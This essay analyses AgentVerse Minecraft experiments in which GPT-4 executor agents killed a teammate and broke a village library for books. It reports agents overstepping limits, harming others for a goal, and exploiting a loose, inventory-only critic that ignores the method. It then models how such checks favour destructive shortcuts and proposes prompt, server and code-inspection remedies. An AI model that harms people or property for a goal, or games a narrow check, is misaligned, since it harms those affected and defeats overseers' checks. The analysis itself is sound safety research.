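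In the other game, the two agents needed three books. Alice reported that she was still struggling to kill three cows for leather. Bob replied that he had just failed to craft the books and would keep trying. His executor then broke a library in a village and took the books that dropped.

No agent mentions killing or breaking anything in either exchange. Chen and colleagues cut parts of both painting messages, but the missing parts are very unlikely to have contained a plan to kill Bob, since he agreed to drop his wool. The cases are therefore no evidence that discussion can lead a group of agents to decide to do harm. The harmful step came later, when the auxiliary agent summarized the discussion, when Voyager split the assignment into sub-tasks, or when it wrote the code.

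Chen and colleagues interpret both cases as attempts to be more efficient, in which an agent harms others or destroys a library instead of gathering raw materials. They add that such behavior could be dangerous once agents work alongside people in the real world.

This account fits the library much better than the killing. Bob had already gathered the wool and sticks and agreed to hand them over, so killing him let Alice's executor skip only the handover. There are at least two other possible explanations. The instruction may have become garbled on its way from the discussion to the executor, or the executor may have made an ordinary Minecraft move that no rule forbade.

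### What the executor could do

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, print the prompt that tells GPT-4 how to write code for a character. It includes a list of ready-made commands, of which these matter most here:

| Command | What it does |
|---|---|
| `mineBlock` | Breaks and collects blocks of a given type within 32 blocks of the character |
| `killMob` | Attacks the nearest creature of a given type within 32 blocks and collects what it drops |
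| `craftItem` | Crafts an object at a nearby crafting table |
| `getItemFromChest` | Takes items out of a chest |
| `depositItemIntoChest` | Puts items into a chest |

The list has no command for dropping an item or handing it to another player. Wang and colleagues designed Voyager to play alone, so it had nobody to hand things to. An executor could still write code for a handover or leave the items in a chest. In the bookshelf run, the characters dropped materials and picked them up, so a handover was possible in the AgentVerse games.

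The prompt also contains eleven rules for writing code. They require the model to use `killMob` instead of attacking directly and `mineBlock` instead of digging directly, but they do not limit what it may kill or break. One rule includes the words "Do not cheat", but it concerns how far away the code may search for blocks.

Chen and colleagues describe no changes to this prompt. They may have made some, since they had to adapt a single-player agent to a shared world, but they don't mention adding a rule against harming teammates or buildings.

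### Why Alice's executor might have killed Bob

The wording of the commands makes it plausible that a garbled instruction led to Bob's death. The auxiliary agent might have summarized Alice's job as "collect the items dropped by Bob and craft a painting." Among the ready-made commands, only `killMob` mentions dropped items in its description ("Attack the mob and collect its dropped item"). Chen and colleagues describe what happened to Bob in almost the same words. A model looking for a way to collect dropped items could have picked `killMob` because its description matched the instruction, then used it on the wrong target.

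The way Voyager chooses tasks may have contributed. Its prompt for choosing the next task requires a short phrase in a set format, such as "Kill [quantity] [mob]", and excludes trading tasks because the program cannot verify them from the player's own status. Wang and colleagues wrote this prompt for an agent that picks its own goals, whereas AgentVerse executors receive theirs from the group. But the sub-tasks in the AgentVerse paper's cow example have much the same form. If the same restrictions applied, killing Bob would have fit the format, unlike accepting wool from him.

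*Collaborating Action by Action* provides some general support for this explanation. In that study, the performance of Minecraft agents fell by as much as 15% when they had to communicate detailed plans. However, this figure measures task performance, not attacks on teammates.

The code for `killMob` is evidence against a simple mix-up. The command looks for a creature by the name of its type, such as "pig", but Mineflayer, the software library that controls the characters, stores a player's username separately from this type name. A call to kill "Bob" would therefore find no target in the version that Wang and colleagues print. To kill him, the executor would have had to target the nearest "player" or write its own attack. This suggests that the model had identified Bob as a player, although it may still have misunderstood what it was supposed to do with him.

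The shortcut explanation has a different problem, which is that killing Bob would normally take longer than accepting his wool. A player has 20 health points. If each blow removes $d$ points, and Bob has no armor and does not recover in the meantime, killing him takes

$$\left\lceil \frac{20}{d} \right\rceil$$

blows. That is 20 blows with a bare fist, which removes one point, or five with a wooden sword, which removes four. Alice's character would have to walk over to Bob and pick up the items in either case, so the fight only adds time.

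Killing Bob could still have been a shortcut if he never dropped the items. His executor had no ready-made command for dropping them and may have failed to write one that worked. Alice's executor would then have faced a teammate who kept the wool. The paper doesn't report whether Bob's executor tried to drop anything, or how long Alice's executor waited.

It is also unclear whether the killing produced any wool. In ordinary Minecraft, players drop everything they carry when they die, but in the original Voyager experiments, a character that died kept its inventory. If Chen and colleagues left this setting unchanged, Bob would have dropped nothing when he died, and the "dropped items" must have been things he had put down himself or things the code was written to collect, whether or not they were there. The one-line description could summarize the program rather than what happened when it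 ran.

Finally, the killing could have been an ordinary game move. Minecraft players routinely kill animals and monsters for materials, and an executor that treated Bob as another creature with useful items would kill him too. This would explain why nothing stopped the executor, but not why it attacked a teammate who was about to give it what it needed, which experienced players don't usually do.

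A garbled instruction is the most likely of the three explanations, because it explains why an agent would attack with so little to gain. This remains a conjecture without the auxiliary agent's summary or the executor's code.

### Why Bob's executor might have broken the library

In Minecraft, a bookshelf drops three books when a player breaks it, unless the player uses a tool with the Silk Touch enchantment. Bob needed exactly three books, so one shelf from the library was enough.

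Making the books would have taken much more work. The agents needed nine sugar canes for the paper and three pieces of leather. Alice had not managed to kill three cows, and even three would have provided enough leather only about 63% of the time, because each cow drops zero, one or two pieces with equal probability.

Bob's assignment was also badly timed. He had promised to keep crafting books while Alice was still looking for the leather he needed to make them. His executor could have hunted cows itself, but if there was a village nearby, breaking a shelf was far quicker because it took only one call to `mineBlock`.

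The stored code that the executors started with may have made the ordinary route even harder. It came from a folder labeled "trial1". In the first trial that Wang and colleagues report, Voyager obtained 63 different items, but no leather, paper, sugar cane or books. If the folder comes from that trial, Bob's executor had general code for mining and fighting but no proven routine for any step specific to making a book.

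Breaking the shelves was therefore a shortcut, but it was also an ordinary game move. Human players commonly take books from village libraries, and GPT-4 had probably read advice to do so. In Voyager, GPT-3.5 also gives the code-writing model general suggestions on how to solve the task, and the tip could have come from there.

The instruction may have been garbled here too, but the behavior can be explained without that. The summary may have changed "craft three books" to "get three books", in which case breaking a shelf was a valid way to follow the instruction. Otherwise, the executor ignored the word "craft".

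The amount of damage is uncertain. Chen and colleagues write in the text of their paper that an agent destroyed "an entire village library", but the line in the figure mentions only breaking the library to get books. One shelf provided everything Bob needed, so destroying the whole building would have been inefficient. If the executor did destroy it, it may have been running a program that broke every bookshelf it found. If it broke only one or two shelves, the shortcut explanation holds, but the text exaggerates the damage.

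### A check that ignores the method

Voyager uses another copy of GPT-4, which Wang and colleagues call a critic, to judge whether a sub-task has succeeded. After the code has run, the critic receives the task and a description of the character's situation, including its inventory, health, position and the types of blocks nearby. Wang and colleagues left out the list of nearby creatures and players because they considered it unhelpful for judging success, so the critic had no direct way to detect that Bob was missing.

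In one example in the critic's prompt, the task is to kill a zombie and the inventory contains rotten flesh, which zombies drop. The stated conclusion is that the character must have killed a zombie. The same reasoning would lead the critic to conclude from three books in Bob's inventory that he had crafted them. The code-writing model is also told in its prompt that the check will be based on the final inventory.

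The AgentVerse discussion agents had a similarly narrow view. Leaving aside the lists of sub-tasks, their feedback $r$ depended only on the goal $g$ and the inventories in the new state $s_{new}$, and not on how the agents had got their materials:

$$r = \rho(I(s_{new}), g),$$

where $I$ picks out the inventories and $\rho$ compares them with the goal. If a handover and a killing both leave Alice with one piece of wool and eight sticks, her part of the feedback is identical. Bob might have lost some other belongings, but an inventory list would not explain how.

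This feedback did not train the models to be destructive, because no weights changed. It could still favor destructive methods within a run, since an executor keeps rewriting its program until the critic accepts the result or the attempts run out. Suppose each attempt uses a destructive method with probability $q$, which succeeds with probability $b$, and otherwise uses an ordinary method, which succeeds with probability $a$. The share of successes that come from the destructive method is

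$$\frac{qb}{(1-q)a + qb}.$$

Suppose an executor tries something destructive in only 5% of its attempts. If the destructive method works 90% of the time and the ordinary one works 10% of the time, about 32% of the successes will be destructive. If both methods work equally well, the share stays at 5%. Difficult tasks can therefore make a rarely tried method look like a strong preference. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published the actual rates, but Bob was in a similar situation because he had already failed to craft the books and had no leather.

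A destructive method that passes the check may also be reused in later tasks. The original Voyager saves successful code under a description of what it does and gives it to the model again when a similar task comes up. It would save code that gets books by breaking shelves just as it would save code that makes them from leather and paper. Chen and colleagues do not mention whether their executors kept saving new code.

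### Side effects, loose goals and intent

Both cases are called "destructive", but the harm played a different role in each. Damage can be a side effect that contributes nothing to the goal, as when a character tramples a field on its way to a cow. An agent can also exploit a loosely stated goal by meeting the wording, or passing the check, in a way that the person who set the goal would reject. Saying that an agent intended harm is a stronger claim, because it requires that the agent wanted the victim to suffer the damage, or at least knew about the damage and chose it as a means.

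At most, Bob's executor exploited a loose check by taking books from somebody else's building when its job was to craft them. Breaking any more shelves after the first was a side effect, because the first had already supplied the three books. The executor may not have known there was a library, because Voyager describes the surroundings as a list of block types. That list would include "bookshelf" but not that the shelf belonged to a building or a village.

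The killing looks more like intentional harm because the executor had to aim at Bob. But if the executor confused collecting dropped items with killing a creature for its items, it did not really choose to harm a teammate. Even if it understood the difference, the harm would have been a way to get wool rather than the purpose of the attack. Placing the wool and sticks on the ground next to Bob would test this, because an executor whose only goal was to get the materials would pick them up and leave him alone.

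The games also give little information about how GPT-4 would weigh more serious harm. A dead Minecraft character soon returns, and nobody in the village needs the books. A model that breaks a bookshelf in a game may have correctly concluded that the damage doesn't matter. But the same model might treat somebody's files or equipment the same way if it is told only what result to produce.

### Preventing it

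Chen and colleagues offer no specific remedy. They call preventing such behavior a critical area for future research and, when discussing limitations, describe reducing it as a promising direction. The executor's design still suggests several places to intervene.

The simplest change would be to add a sentence to the code-writing prompt forbidding attacks on players and the breaking of village buildings. This would also help show which explanation is right. If the executor made an ordinary game move that no rule forbade, the added sentence should stop most of the harm. If the instructions were garbled, giving the executor the full discussion, or a ready-made command for handing over items, should work better. If the executor was looking for shortcuts, it should break the library more often when cows are scarce and less often when Bob starts with leather in his inventory.

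The researchers could also enforce a rule outside the model, for example by turning off fighting between players on the Minecraft server. This would have protected Bob whatever the executor wrote, but it would not correct a misunderstood plan. Alice's executor might have kept hitting Bob without effect until it ran out of attempts, and the inventory feedback would have shown only that the painting was unfinished.

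Unlike agents that act one step at a time, Voyager writes a whole program before its character moves, so another program or model can inspect the code first. An attack on a player is fairly easy to spot in the code. Breaking a bookshelf is harder to judge, because the same call to `mineBlock` is harmless when the agent placed the shelf itself. The inspector would need to know who placed the shelf, and Voyager's description of the world does not include that.
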